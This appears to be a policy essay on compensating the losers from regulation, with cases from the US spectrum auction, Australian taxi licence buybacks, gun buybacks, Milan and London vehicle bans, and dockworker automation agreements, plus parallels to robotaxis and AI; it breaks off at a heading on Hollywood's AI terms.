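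The best-known reverse auction took place in the United States in 2016 and 2017. Mobile phone companies wanted frequencies that television stations were using. The regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, offered stations money to go off the air, share a channel or move to a less useful band. It sold the freed frequencies to the phone companies in a linked auction. The price offered to stations fell as the auction went on, and it differed between stations because some would interfere with more neighbouring stations than others.

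The sale could go ahead only if the phone companies' bids covered the payments to the stations. The commission first tried to clear 126 megahertz, for which the stations wanted $86.4 billion and the phone companies bid about $23 billion. It then lowered the target three times, to 84 megahertz. By then the stations' price had fallen to $10.05 billion and the phone companies bid $19.8 billion, so 175 stations sold, for an average of about $57 million each. The winners therefore paid the losers in full and up front, and the Treasury received more than $7 billion of what was left.

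Stations could refuse to sell and stay on the air, so a sale was good evidence of consent. But the commission also moved nearly a thousand other stations to new channels. The broadcasters' trade association had sued over how the commission would protect the coverage of the stations that stayed on the air, and lost. A separate fund covered the costs of stations that changed channels, but viewers who lost a channel received no compensation.

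### Taxi licences in New South Wales

Governments have rarely used auctions to compensate taxi owners, and New South Wales arrived at its price through seven years of argument. In Sydney, the average taxi licence, or plate, was worth about A$425,000 at the peak in 2011, according to The Conversation. Uber then began operating without plates, which broke the existing rules. By December 2015, when the state government moved to legalise Uber, plates were selling for A$220,000. The government offered owners A$20,000 a plate for at most two plates, which was less than 5% of the peak price and about 9% of the December 2015 price. Owners kept their plates, so this was not yet a true buyback, but by 2022 a plate sold for only about A$30,000.

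Many owners wanted their taxi plates' old value back. One group told a NSW Parliament (2020) hearing that it rejected a buyback in principle unless the terms were fair, and asked for the 2014 market price plus lost income. The government later left out of its budget a proposal for A$200,000 a plate. The NSW Taxi Council, the industry's main body, said this angered the industry.

In September 2022 the New South Wales government offered A$100,000 for each Sydney plate, up to six per owner, as part of a plan to remove the limit on taxi numbers, The New Daily (2022) reported. Some of the government's backbenchers revolted. The Greek Herald's *‘Wanted to leave a legacy for my kids’* describes how about 500 owners gathered outside the state parliament on 20 October. One sign read "The NSW Government cancelled my retirement." The fight was mostly about money by this time, and a taxi operator at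 the protest said of the ride-hailing companies, "We are not asking to shut down anyone."

On 7 November the government raised the offer to A$150,000 for Sydney plates and between A$40,000 and A$195,000 for regional ones. It called this its final offer and said it would drop the legislation and order a review if the industry refused, according to the NSW Liberals, who led the government. The Taxi Council's board accepted, saying that owners had already waited seven years, an independent valuation could take two more, and only two weeks of parliament remained (NSW Taxi Council (2022)). Parliament passed the bill within days, with roughly 90% of members in favour.

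Passengers paid for the deal through a state levy on taxi and ride-hailing trips. The new package raised the levy from A$1 to A$1.20 and extended it to 2030, because the total cost had grown from A$645 million to A$905 million (The New Daily's *Higher taxi plate levy proposed in New South Wales* (2022)). Passengers were among the main winners from cheaper rides, so this is close to the transfer that is only hypothetical in the Kaldor-Hicks test. However, passengers who had never used Uber also paid the levy.

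The A$150,000 payment was five times what a plate would then fetch, but only about two-thirds of the December 2015 price and about a third of the 2011 peak. Some owners were still in deep trouble. In a speech on the *Point to Point Transport Amendment Bill 2022*, Greenwich, a member of the state parliament, described a couple who had paid over A$350,000 for a plate and still owed more than A$300,000. Another man owned eight Sydney plates, two more than the cap, and had already sold the family home.

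The A$20,000 payment did not end the resistance. The extra A$50,000 in November 2022 seems to have done much more to reduce it, because an organisation that had brought 500 people onto the streets in October was asking the minister to pass the bill three weeks later. But the owners had little to gain from waiting, and the government was also under pressure from a state election only four months away. There was no similar group of unpaid owners for comparison. The settlement can't have made it easier to introduce ride-hailing, which had been legal for years. At most, it bought acceptance of the government's final step, cancelling the plates.

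### Victoria and the other states

Victoria made a larger payment much sooner. It cancelled all its taxi licences under a 2017 law and paid owners in Melbourne A$100,000 for the first licence and A$50,000 for each of the next three. Licence prices there had peaked at around A$500,000 in 2010–11 and had fallen to about A$175,000 by April 2016. In all, 4,139 holders received A$329 million.

The details caused much of the anger. Officials calculated payments separately for each legal owner, so someone with four licences in one name got A$250,000, while someone who had put each licence in a separate company, trust or pension fund got A$400,000. Victoria also set up a hardship fund, for which officials expected at least 150 applications and received 1,247. They paid 693 applicants a total of A$56.75 million. The tax office then treated the hardship money as income and generally took between 25%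 and 45% of it, often after recipients had paid it to their banks. One owner told the parliamentary committee that it might have been better to get nothing. Other witnesses described lost homes, broken marriages and suicides.

Under a 1983 law, Victoria could change or revoke licences without compensation. In 2012 a review led by the economist Allan Fels found no legal or economic grounds for paying owners if reform lowered the value of their licences, because that value came from a scarcity the government had created. This is close to Kaplow's argument that investors should bear the risk of a change in the law. But banks had accepted the licences as security for loans, and the tax office had charged capital gains tax when owners sold them, which helps explain why a driver would think of one as property. The committee also pointed out that Fels had assumed owners would keep their licences.

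The Victorian committee collected the terms in other states. They are shown here with The Conversation's figure for the peak price in Sydney and the later New South Wales settlement. The committee warned against strict comparisons because the states' industries differ in size and in the kinds of licence they used.

| State | Earlier price of a city licence | Payment per city licence | What happened to the licence |
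|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | A$425,000 (2011) | A$20,000, then A$150,000 | Kept at first, cancelled under the 2022 law |
| Victoria | About A$500,000 (2010–11) | A$100,000 for the first, A$50,000 for the next three | Cancelled |
| Western Australia | Up to A$325,000 (2013–14) | A$20,000, then A$100,000 to A$250,255 | Sold to the state or converted |
| South Australia | A$377,000 (2011) | A$30,000 | Kept |

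Western Australia's buyback was probably the best designed. It was voluntary, and officials valued each standard Perth licence individually, based on what the owner had paid, how long they had held it and how much it had earned. Someone who bought at the peak could get more than someone who had collected rent on a licence for 25 years. Owners who had recently sold privately could claim the difference between the sale price and what the buyback would have paid them, so those who sold early to limit their losses were not penalised. A 10% levy on booked fares, capped at A$10 a trip, covered the buyback's A$119 million cost.

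The Australian Capital Territory, by contrast, paid nothing. Its government noted that 43% of its permanent licences had not changed hands since 1995, and that people who bought at the average price in 2005 or earlier had already made a profit. This is a fair argument against paying every owner the same amount, but a weak reason to pay nothing to those who bought in 2012.

### Lawsuits by licence holders

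Taxi owners have also sued governments for changing the rules, and they have mostly lost. In 2016 a Western Australian judge told drivers who wanted the state to prosecute Uber that the dispute belonged "in the political arena and not in the courts" (The New Daily (2016)). Queensland's Court of Appeal dismissed a claim that the state had broken a contract with licence holders by letting Uber compete with them (Queensland Judgments (2020)). In Ireland, which deregulated taxis in 2000, three drivers lost test cases on which more than 1,100 similar claims depended (The Irish Times' *Taxi-drivers lose High Court case over deregulation of industry*).

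Even a large payment may not prevent a lawsuit, as Quebec's experience shows. The province paid permit owners more than C$873 million, but they sued for the rest of what their permits had been worth before Uber. A trial judge awarded them nearly C$144 million more in 2024, but the Court of Appeal overturned the award in March 2026. Langlois' *Taxi-owner permits* (2026) sets out the court's three reasons: the permits were a privilege granted by the state, not property it could expropriate; owners could still run taxis, so they had lost a monopoly but not every reasonable use of the permit; and the province had gained nothing by abolishing the permits. The owners' representative, Dama Metellus, asked the Supreme Court of Canada in May 2026 to hear an appeal (Trudel Johnston & Lespérance's *Metellus v. Attorney General of Quebec*).

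Owners have done better when they could point to someone who broke or ignored existing rules. In 2024 an Ontario court found that the city of Ottawa had harmed the holders of 1,188 taxi plates by negligently failing to enforce its own by-law against Uber (Canadian Lawyer's *The city allowed Uber to operate illegally for two years without consequence*). The court left the damages to be decided later. In Australia, Uber settled a class action over its unlicensed early years for A$271.8 million, to be shared among about 8,700 owners and drivers, an average of about A$31,000 each before any costs (Ta Nea's *Taxi drivers win $271.8 million settlement in landmark Uber case* (2025)). In London, 13,000 black cab drivers who claimed £340m from Uber lost in October 2026 because they had waited too long to sue (Koopman's *Uber beats London cabbies in £340m court battle* (2026)).

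If a driverless taxi company waits for a permit before it carries passengers, taxi owners can't sue it for launching illegally. Courts have also seldom made governments compensate them for issuing new permits, so the owners' bargaining power is likely to come mainly from politics.

### Gun buybacks

A gun ban works only if people bring in their guns, whereas a government can cancel a taxi licence on paper. New Zealand's parliament passed its ban on 11 April 2019, less than a month after the Christchurch attack, and the police held their first collection event in July. Owners had until 20 December to sell their banned guns to the state, have a gunsmith modify them, with a subsidy of up to NZ$300, or apply for permission to keep them.

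By February 2020 the police had recorded 61,332 guns as collected or modified, according to the *Auditor-General's overview*. They had paid owners NZ$102 million by the deadline and expected the final figure to be about NZ$120 million, within the NZ$150 million budget. Administration cost far more than the NZ$18 million the police had first estimated, quickly and with limited information from Australia. They later expected to spend up to NZ$35 million, or about 29 cents for every dollar of compensation. They ran 605 local events, each of which typically needed at least 16 police staff and nine contractors.

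The Auditor-General could not tell how many owners had complied, because nobody knew how many banned guns there were. Police estimates ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so the scheme may have dealt with nearly all of them or only about a quarter. The exception was military-style semi-automatics, whose owners had needed a special endorsement. The police had records of up to 15,037 of these guns and accounted for 95% of them, although just over 4,200 of those were still being processed, including some that their owners had applied to keep. Even so, the records helped a great deal, because the police could telephone the owners and the owners knew that the police had their names.

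People could hand in a gun and still oppose the law. In a survey at 19 collection events, 93% of the 438 people interviewed reported a good experience, but they had already chosen to come and were asked about the event, not the ban. The police had no other formal way of tracking gun owners' opinions, although their auditors had recommended it. Some of the opposition moved into politics. ACT, the only party to vote against the ban, went from one seat to ten at the 2020 election. One of its new MPs, Nicole McKee, had been a spokesperson for licensed gun owners and became the minister in charge of firearms law in 2023. ACT campaigned on many other issues, so the gun ban explains only part of its rise.

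After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia's federal and state governments banned most semi-automatic rifles and bought back about 640,000 guns, paid for with a temporary income tax levy. Gun owners held large protest rallies. In 1998 One Nation, a new party that opposed the gun laws, won 11 seats in Queensland's state election, though immigration and economic grievances also drew voters to it. In December 2025, after the attack at Bondi Beach, the federal government announced another national buyback and proposed to split the cost with the states.

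A buyback backed by criminal penalties collects items from people who oppose the law as well as those who accept it. The number of guns surrendered is therefore a poor measure of how many owners have stopped resisting. The American television stations are better evidence of acceptance, because they could have refused the offer.

### Taxi permits and driverless cars

The closest AI parallel is a city that sold taxi permits and is now deciding whether to license driverless cars. In New York, opposition has so far kept Waymo out. If the city bought back its taxi medallions, it would have one advantage over New Zealand's police, because it knows who owns each medallion. It could cancel them on a set date without having to search for hidden ones.

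The price would be harder to settle. Uber and Lyft cut the value of New York's medallions long before any robotaxi arrived. A city that wanted to pay only for losses caused by driverless cars would start from the price just before it announced the new permits. Owners who had borrowed at the peak would want the peak price, as such owners did in Sydney. Western Australia's method seems a reasonable compromise, because it gives more money to the people who paid most and have earned least. The city should also follow Western Australia's example on early sellers and check how the payments will be taxed before making them.

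The timing of payment matters at least as much. In New South Wales, seven years passed between the first small payment and the settlement, while owners' debts and anger grew. A city could avoid this delay by paying on the day it issues the first driverless permit, which would also make its promise of compensation easier to believe. In return, it could ask owners to give up any right to sue.

A levy on driverless rides could cover the cost. Suppose 5,000 permits each lose $60,000 in value, or $300 million in total. A $1 charge on 50 million rides a year would raise that in six years, not counting interest. To pay the owners at the start, the city would have to borrow the money and bear the risk that fewer people than expected used the service. If it waited for the levy to come in before paying, the owners would bear that risk and would probably resist more.

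A buyback does much less for people who drive taxis but don't own the permit. Only A$1.1 million of South Australia's A$32 million taxi package went to people who leased a licence from someone else. The Massachusetts drivers who helped stop the driverless-car bill mostly work through apps, in their own cars, and have no scarce permit to sell. Buying back every medallion in Boston would not change their reasons for opposing such a bill.

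## Subsidies for replacing banned cars and equipment

A buyback does little for people who still need the thing they give up. A plumber who hands in a banned van, for example, still needs a van for work. Governments that ban everyday equipment therefore often offer a scrappage subsidy, which helps pay for a replacement and usually requires the owner to give up the old item.

A subsidy can cover an owner's loss and still leave them unable to afford a legal replacement. Suppose a ban cuts the value of an old diesel car from €4,000 to €500, and the cheapest suitable legal car costs €9,000. A €3,500 grant would cover the loss, but after selling the old car the owner needs €8,500 to buy the replacement, so the grant leaves them €5,000 short. Paying the full €8,500 would overcompensate the owner, who would get a newer car that will probably last longer. But a household without savings can't use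 the smaller grant, and if the city pays only after the purchase, the household must first find the whole €8,500. A low-interest loan alongside the grant would help.

Eligibility rules leave other people out. An income limit saves public money, but a household just above it bears the whole loss. A residence rule excludes commuters who drive in from outside the city. People who replaced their cars early may get nothing. Western Australia avoided this problem when it paid taxi owners who had already sold their licences.

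### Milan's ban on older cars

In July 2018 Giuseppe Sala, the centre-left mayor of Milan, announced a weekday ban on the most polluting vehicles in Area B, where 97% of the city's population lives. Owners could not pay to get around the ban, but they had 50 free days of access in the first year. *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) examined how the ban affected votes.

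The ban used the European Union's emission standards, which run from Euro 0 for the oldest cars to Euro 6 for the newest. From February 2019 it covered Euro 0 petrol cars and diesels up to Euro 3, and in October it was extended to Euro 4 diesels. Euro 4 petrol cars and Euro 5 diesels stayed legal, so a diesel owner could lose the use of a car while a neighbour with a petrol car of the same age could keep driving. The ban affected 118,259 vehicles, including 34,302 Euro 4 diesels, in a city with 684,384 registered vehicles.

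The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,073 Milan car owners in January 2021. Of these, 293 had owned a Euro 4 diesel when Sala announced the ban, and 412 had owned one of three similar but legal types. Most of the rest had newer cars and served as a further check. The affected owners reported a median loss of €3,750, or about 17% of residents' median annual income.

The survey also asked how people had voted in the European Parliament election of May 2019. Lega, a populist right-wing party, was the main opponent of the ban. One of its leading politicians complained that Milan was becoming "a city for the rich only". *Robustness checking and exploration*, a notebook by Reinstein and others who re-examined the data, gives the share of each group that voted for Lega before and after the announcement.

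| Car owned in July 2018 | Banned? | Voted Lega in March 2018 | Voted Lega in May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 4 diesel | Yes | 13% | 24% |
| Euro 4 petrol | No | 12% | 18% |
| Euro 5 diesel | No | 14% | 15% |
| Euro 5 petrol | No | 19% | 22% |

The ban did not cover Euro 5 cars, and in 2019 the diesel owners in that group were 7 percentage points less likely than the petrol owners to vote for Lega. If the same gap had held among Euro 4 owners, 11% of the diesel owners would have voted for Lega. Instead, 24% did, 13 points more. Colantone and colleagues made this comparison with regressions. Most adjusted for age, sex, education and income, and some adjusted for earlier votes. Their six estimates ranged from 9.4 to 18.3 points and averaged 13.5, a large rise for a party that 24.4% of the sample supported. The mayor's party did not detectably lose votes among affected owners. Lega's new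 voters came mostly from small parties.

The true effect may be smaller. The gap was already 6 points in March 2018, before anyone knew of the ban, so the raw figures suggest a shift of about 7. Adjusting for the owners' characteristics and their 2018 vote brings the estimate back up to 11.5, so the result depends heavily on the adjustments. In *A Comment on "The Political Consequences of Green Policies"*, Caro, Labovich and colleagues (2024) reproduced the results and broadly confirmed the conclusions, but found smaller effects and suggested that the original ones might be overstated. The survey also relied on people's memory of a vote cast 20 months earlier, and its respondents were richer and younger than the city's average.

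Even so, an effect of 7 points would be politically important. Voting takes little effort, so people may vote in protest against a policy even when they have little chance of reversing it. The Euro 4 diesel owners also voted more than four months before the ban applied to them, so they were reacting to a loss they expected.

Affected owners seem to have objected to having to pay. They were no more hostile to environmental policy than other owners, and they expressed more interest in donating to a local clean-air group. But they were 36 points more likely to agree that protecting the environment was the job of governments and big firms more than of citizens. Compensation can address this kind of objection more easily than opposition to clean-air policy itself.

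### The owners whom Milan compensated

Milan offered compensation in two rounds. The first opened on 8 April 2019, seven weeks before the election, to residents with an adjusted household income below €25,000, or €28,000 for people aged 65 and over. Comune di Milano's *Bando di assegnazione di contributi per l'acquisto di veicoli* (2019) required applicants to own a vehicle and scrap it. In 2020 the city dropped the income limit. The budget was €1 million for the first round and €8.5 million for the second, according to a 2022 working paper by Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues. The average payment rose from €2,328 to €3,557, close to the median loss in the survey.

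Demand soon exceeded the funding. Trasporti-Italia's *Con gli incentivi del Comune di Milano prenotati 448 veicoli* reported that the first €1 million of the 2020 round would pay for 302 vehicles for private residents, while more than 2,700 applications were waiting. Only 106 of those vehicles were cars, and 134 were electric bicycles. An e-bike may suit someone who rarely drove, but it is a poor replacement for a car used to carry tools or a disabled relative.

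In the survey, affected owners who received a payment were no more likely than unaffected owners to vote for Lega or switch to it. This finding, the one advocates of compensation would most like to rely on, rests on very few people. Colantone and colleagues do not report how many owners received a payment, and Bocconi University's *Distribution costs will make or break green transition* describes them only as "a minority" of affected voters.

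The regressions in the working paper imply, as a rough estimate, that about 9% of affected owners, or around 25 people, received compensation. Support for Lega rose by 18.3 points among all affected owners and by 20.7 points among those without compensation. The change among recipients was 25.4 points lower than among those without compensation, so a recipient share of about 9% would explain the 2.4-point difference between the first two figures.

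Recipients had to hear about the scheme, qualify, apply and usually pay the rest of the purchase price, so they were not a random sample of the losers. Lega supporters may have been less willing to ask a centre-left city government for help, in which case recipients would have voted differently from other affected owners even without a payment. Colantone and colleagues reply that the first round favoured poorer residents, who if anything lean more towards Lega than towards the mayor's party. This partly addresses the concern about the first round, but the second had no income limit and a much larger budget.

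A more serious problem is that the survey counted anyone who had received compensation by January 2021, but the election took place in May 2019. Comune di Milano's *Area B. In six months the transit of polluting cars decreased* (2019) shows that by 17 October 2019 the city had reserved grants for 95 citizens and 35 businesses and had paid for 18 scrapped vehicles. Nearly all the recipients in the survey must therefore have received their money after they voted. Some may have voted expecting a grant, but in May 2019 only low-income residents could apply, and the city had not announced that it would lift the income limit.

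Colantone and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not claim to have shown that compensation caused the difference. The Milan case is fairly good evidence that uncompensated losses change how people vote, but very weak evidence that compensation prevents this. A better test would compare applicants just below the €25,000 limit with similar people just above it, in an election held after the city had paid.

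### London's low-emission zone

London charged people for driving older vehicles instead of banning the vehicles. On 29 August 2023, the mayor, Sadiq Khan, extended the Ultra Low Emission Zone from inner London to the whole city. Drivers of vehicles that failed the standard paid £12.50 a day, or £3,250 a year for someone driving every weekday. According to the Mayor of London's *Mayor announces scrappage expansion*, 90% of cars seen in outer London on an average day already met the standard. As in Milan, a minority bore most of the cost.

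Transport for London's scrappage scheme opened on 30 January 2023 to low-income and disabled residents, sole traders, charities and businesses with up to ten employees. At the end of July, the city extended it to families receiving child benefit and businesses with fewer than 50 employees (Transport for London, *The UK's largest-ever scrappage scheme now open to all Londoners*). From 21 August, every Londoner whose car failed the emissions standard could apply for £2,000. Small businesses could get up to £21,000 for replacing three vans. The city raised the scheme's budget to £160 million.

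Most car owners therefore had only eight days between becoming eligible and facing the charge. Widening eligibility gradually also rewarded people who waited. Someone who didn't qualify in the spring but replaced their car anyway, as the city wanted, had no old car left to scrap when the rules changed.

Five Conservative-led councils challenged the Ulez expansion in the High Court and lost. BBC's *Ulez scrappage scheme extended to all Londoners* reported that the mayor announced the scheme's extension the week after the ruling, so it can't have persuaded the councils to drop their case. Opponents also stole the zone's cameras, cut their cables or painted over their lenses. The Metropolitan Police recorded about 500 such crimes between April and the end of August, and the total had reached nearly 1,000 by the end of October.

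The attacks continued, and probably became more frequent, after every owner qualified for a grant. This does not show that the grants failed. The outer cameras were first used to charge drivers on 29 August, which gave people more reason to attack them, and a few determined people can disable many cameras. Some attackers may have objected to surveillance or to the mayor, and a grant towards a newer car would not have changed their minds.

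The elections are equally hard to interpret. In a July 2023 by-election, the Conservatives held the outer London seat of Uxbridge and South Ruislip by 495 votes. The Independent reported that Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, blamed Labour's loss on concerns about the zone, but with such a small majority almost any issue could have decided the result. In May 2024 Khan won re-election by about 11 points over a Conservative who had promised to reverse the expansion. By then all owners had been eligible for grants for eight months, but most voters had never had to pay the charge and Labour was well ahead nationally. Unlike the Milan survey, a citywide result can't show how the owners of old cars voted.

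### Digital television in the United States

A much larger replacement scheme caused far less anger. Congress ordered full-power television stations to stop analogue broadcasts on 17 February 2009, after which an older set with an aerial would need a converter box costing roughly $40 to $80. From January 2008, any household could request two $40 coupons while supplies lasted. Households did not have to hand in the old television or prove a low income, and the coupon reduced the price at the till, so they did not have to wait for a refund.

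The scheme's weakness was its budget. Congress had capped spending at $1.5 billion, including administrative costs, and in early January 2009 the government reached the limit on the coupons it could promise. Many households had let their coupons expire after 90 days, but the money set aside for those coupons became available again only gradually. New applicants went on a waiting list that soon grew to millions of requests. The research firm Nielsen estimated that 6.5 million homes were still completely unprepared.

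Congress then moved the deadline to 12 June and added up to $650 million, and by June Nielsen's figure had fallen below three million. The delay imposed costs on stations that had to keep two transmitters running and on phone companies waiting for the frequencies. But the winning bidders at auction had already paid the government about $19 billion for those frequencies, and the coupon programme cost a small fraction of that.

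There were many complaints and calls for technical help, but no protest movement comparable to the one in London. The coupons probably helped. However, converter boxes were cheap and many viewers gained a sharper picture and extra channels, so there might have been little organised resistance even without coupons. No comparable group of Americans went through the switch without them, so there is no way to tell how much difference the coupons made.

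### Why some schemes stayed calm

The programs differed most obviously in how much people still had to pay after the subsidy. An American household might pay up to $40 for each box, or nothing. A Londoner with a £2,000 grant could still need several thousand pounds for a suitable car, and most of the affected Milanese had no grant when they voted.

Eligibility and timing probably mattered as well. The American scheme was open to everyone more than a year before the deadline, while Milan and London started with restricted groups and admitted everyone else late. An income limit may make sense when the budget is small, but it leaves many losers with a reason to resist. A government that can't afford to pay everyone in full could give everyone a basic grant and poorer households more.

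The American experience also supports tying the deadline to the arrival of help. Milan later did this on a small scale. Comune di Milano's *Mobility. Five million euros in contributions from the Municipality* (2022) describes larger grants for households with adjusted incomes up to €20,000, and a later ban on Euro 5 diesels for owners who had already started buying a replacement. This way, owners aren't penalized when a dealer delivers late. If a deadline moves once, people may wait for it to move again, but postponing it only for those who have ordered a replacement limits that risk.

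With only three schemes, and such different costs, these conclusions are tentative, though losers' doubts about promised money are another reason to pay early.

### Replacing AI systems

The AI counterpart would be a rule that forces people or small businesses to replace a tool they depend on. For example, a government might ban an AI model that failed a safety test, and a dental practice that used it for bookings, records and billing would have to switch. There is very little evidence on how small-business owners would react to such a ban, or whether a subsidy would change their reaction.

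The price of the new software might be the smallest part of the loss. If a replacement licence cost the practice $1,000 more, and moving the records and retraining the staff cost $12,000, a voucher for the licence would cover less than a tenth of the bill. Officials would have to base the grant on the cost of switching, which is harder to verify than the price of a converter box.

It would also be difficult to verify that a firm had given up the old item. A scrapyard can certify that it has crushed a car, but a firm that has downloaded a model can delete one copy and keep another. The government could pay when the firm shows that its new system is running, but it would still need inspections to find out whether the old one was in use. The grant also would not reach a freelance consultant who made a living setting up the banned model for dental practices, since the consultant may own nothing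 that needs replacing.

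## Agreements between employers and unions over new machines

Most employees own nothing that a government could buy back or help them replace. But if they are organised, they may be able to keep a machine idle by refusing to work with it, insisting on the old crew size or going on strike. In a job agreement, the union lets the employer bring in the machine in return for guaranteed jobs or pay, early retirement, severance or a share of the savings, usually in some combination.

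### How the exchange works

Suppose a port employs 1,000 dockworkers at $80,000 a year, and new cranes would let 600 people do the same work. Dismissing the other 400 at once would save $320 million in wages over ten years, but the union will strike if the port dismisses anyone. About 5% of dockworkers retire or leave each year, so if the port simply stops hiring, it will be down to 600 in ten years. Paying the workers it doesn't need until then costs about $162 million. The port still saves $158 million, less the price of the cranes, and nobody loses a job. Early retirement can speed this up. A surplus worker with three years left will cost the port $240,000, so the port and the worker may both prefer a $150,000 payment for retiring now.

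Port employers need a union that can bind its members. If 30 crane drivers can shut the port on their own, paying the other 970 workers achieves very little. Employers therefore want one contract, ratified by a vote, that bans strikes while it lasts. The members need assurance too, because the cranes arrive first and much of the guaranteed pay comes later. Their main protection is that they can strike again when the contract expires. The threat of a strike makes an employer's promise easier to believe than a government's promise to a scattered minority, but it also means strikes may resume once the contract ends.

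The employer must also have savings to share, and competition can take them away. If every port installs the same cranes, shipping lines will demand lower charges and the savings will go to them. American dock employers have dealt with this by bargaining through associations whose members all pay, so no port can undercut the others by refusing to pay.

### The Pacific docks after 1960

In the 1950s, gangs of dockworkers still moved most cargo by hand. On the Pacific coast, their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had won rules that limited the weight of each sling load, fixed the size of gangs and sometimes required men to handle the same cargo twice. These rules created work, but the union's leaders expected to lose them eventually, and in 1957 they decided to let the employers buy out the rules. In 1959 the employers put $1.5 million into a first fund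 while the two sides worked out the details.

The union and the employers' body, the Pacific Maritime Association, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement on 18 October 1960. It ended written and unwritten restrictions on sling loads, repeated handling and gang sizes, but kept the safety rules. The change allowed employers to "utilize labor-saving devices" (text in ILWU Local 19, *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)*, 1960). Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* quotes a blunter summary, that employers would be "relieved of the use of unnecessary men".

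In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, for a total of about $29 million including the earlier fund. A longshoreman with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 on retiring at 65, or retire at 62 and receive the same sum in monthly payments of $220. The employers also promised not to lay off fully registered men because of the new methods. If mechanisation reduced the available work, the fund would top up their weekly earnings to 35 hours' pay.

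Only "A" men, the fully registered members, qualified for these benefits, which left out the men with the least secure work. "B" men were partially registered and got work only when the A list ran out. They kept their ordinary welfare and holiday benefits but had no claim on the new fund, according to the encyclopaedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*. Casual workers, who were hired after both groups, got nothing from it either.

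The economist Paul Hartman, who studied the agreement in the 1960s, found that output per hour on the docks grew by roughly 40% in the agreement's first five years. Much of the early gain came from heavier loads and smaller gangs, with little new machinery. The union complained that employers were just working its members harder, and in 1963 it demanded forklifts and other equipment to ease the burden, which the employers resisted (Air Freight News). Because the union had spent decades protecting manual work, its demand for machines is the best evidence that the agreement changed its members' interests and did more than keep them quiet.

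Employment also held up, mainly because trade grew and the Vietnam War sent large amounts of military cargo through Pacific ports. The pay guarantee was not needed, so a new contract dropped it in 1966. The A men shared the unspent $13 million, and the retirement payment rose to $13,000.

Shipping containers spread rapidly in the late 1960s, and employers could have them packed at inland warehouses by members of another union or by non-union workers. Hours on the docks fell just after the longshoremen had given up their protection against falling hours. Many longshoremen also resented the employers' right to hire skilled crane drivers permanently, because it bypassed the union hiring hall, which shared out the work.

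In the next round of bargaining the union asked for a full week's work or pay, no further cuts in gang size and more control over container packing. Talks made little progress on the guarantee or the containers, and the longshoremen walked out on 1 July 1971. The strike lasted 134 days in two parts, separated by a court order that the federal government obtained under a law letting it suspend strikes for 80 days. The settlement in February 1972 guaranteed A men 36 hours' pay a week and B men 18. Pacific dockworkers still have a guarantee, now of up to 40 hours, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*.

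The 1960 agreement ended the old work rules without a strike. Its role in the eleven years of peace that followed is less clear, because the Pacific coast had not had a coastwide strike since 1948. The 1971 dispute was largely about a different machine, the container, which moved work to places that the agreement did not cover. An agreement about AI could have the same problem if, for example, a bank promised not to replace its claims clerks with software and then sent the claims to a contractor that used software for everything.

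Later contracts did not end the argument over automation either. In 2019 the union fought a permit for automated equipment at a Los Angeles terminal, even though its recent contracts with employers had allowed automation, as the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) complained in a letter about the appeal.

### Guaranteed pay in New York

New York's dockworkers belonged to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), and got a more generous guarantee. Employers wanted to cut the standard gang from 20 men to 17. In exchange, they promised regular workers 1,600 hours' pay a year from 1966, whether or not there was work, and later raised this to 2,080 hours, a full working year. As containers took over, many men reported in the morning, found no work and went home, but were still paid.

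The Pacific employers' contributions were fixed in advance, but the New York guarantee cost more as work became scarcer. A charge on the port's cargo funded the guarantee, and raising it gave shippers a reason to use other ports, which left less cargo to charge. The guarantee did not end strikes. The union struck for about a month in early 1965, before the plan took effect, and for 57 days in New York in the winter of 1968–69, while it was in effect.

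The city's newspaper printers fought automation for longer and then accepted it more completely. They set type on machines that cast each line in hot metal, skilled work that computers could largely take over. In 1962–63, a printers' strike over pay, contract dates and automation shut the city's main newspapers for 114 days. Four of the seven papers involved had closed by 1967, although the strike was only one reason. The union then kept most computerised typesetting out for another decade.

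In 1974 the printers' local signed an eleven-year contract with the *New York Times* and the *Daily News*. The contract let the publishers automate as they liked and guaranteed about 1,800 printers jobs for life, with extra money for those who chose to retire early. The *Times* printed its last hot-metal edition in July 1978, and many of its printers learned to paste up pages instead. The publishers could not collect all the savings until the printers retired.

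The printers did get job security in return for accepting the machines, but their bargaining power was already declining. By 1974, newspapers elsewhere had shown that office staff with computers could set a paper, so a strike was less likely to stop publication and the printers could demand less in return for their consent. If they had waited another five years, they might not have got lifetime jobs.

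### Recent disputes over automation and AI

The recent agreements tend to limit the use of machines or set up a procedure for disputes about them. None of the agreements below gives employers the freedom to automate that the printers sold them in 1974.

| Agreement | Length of strike | Main terms on automation or AI | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | 148 days | AI can't receive a writing credit; studios must disclose AI-generated material | May 2026 |
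| Hollywood actors, 2023 | 118 days | Consent and pay for digital copies of performers | June 2026 |
| Atlantic and Gulf ports, 2025 | 3 days | Some new technology, with new hiring; no full automation | September 2030 |
| Hollywood writers, 2026 | None | Earlier terms kept; notice if scripts are licensed to train AI | May 2030 |
| Hollywood actors, 2026 | None | Limits on performers created by AI | Mid-2030 |
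| Hyundai in South Korea, 2026 | 60 hours per worker | Talks about jobs when new businesses start; 500 new hires | Next annual pay round |

The port dispute comes closest to separating the effect of pay from the effect of job protection. On 1 October 2024 the ILA struck at 36 ports. It returned to work after three days because the employers had offered a 62% raise over six years, which would lift top hourly pay from $39 to $63. The two sides postponed the question of automation until 15 January 2025. In November the union declared an impasse over semi-automated equipment, and in December President-elect Donald Trump backed the union, writing that the savings from automation were nowhere near the harm to workers (Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract*).

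The employers and the union settled a week before the deadline. Employers would get more freedom to introduce technology but would have to hire new workers when they did, according to an unnamed source quoted by Fortune (2025), and full automation was ruled out. The law firm Husch Blackwell says the agreement protects existing jobs while allowing equipment such as semi-automated cranes. Nearly 99% of voting union members approved the contract in February.

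The very large raise that ended the October strike did not make the dockworkers accept the machines. Three months later, they were ready to strike again over automation alone. The raise may still have made the January settlement easier, since another strike would have put the raise at risk. But higher hourly pay is poor compensation for workers who expect a machine to take their jobs, because they stop receiving it when they lose the job.

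### Hollywood's AI terms

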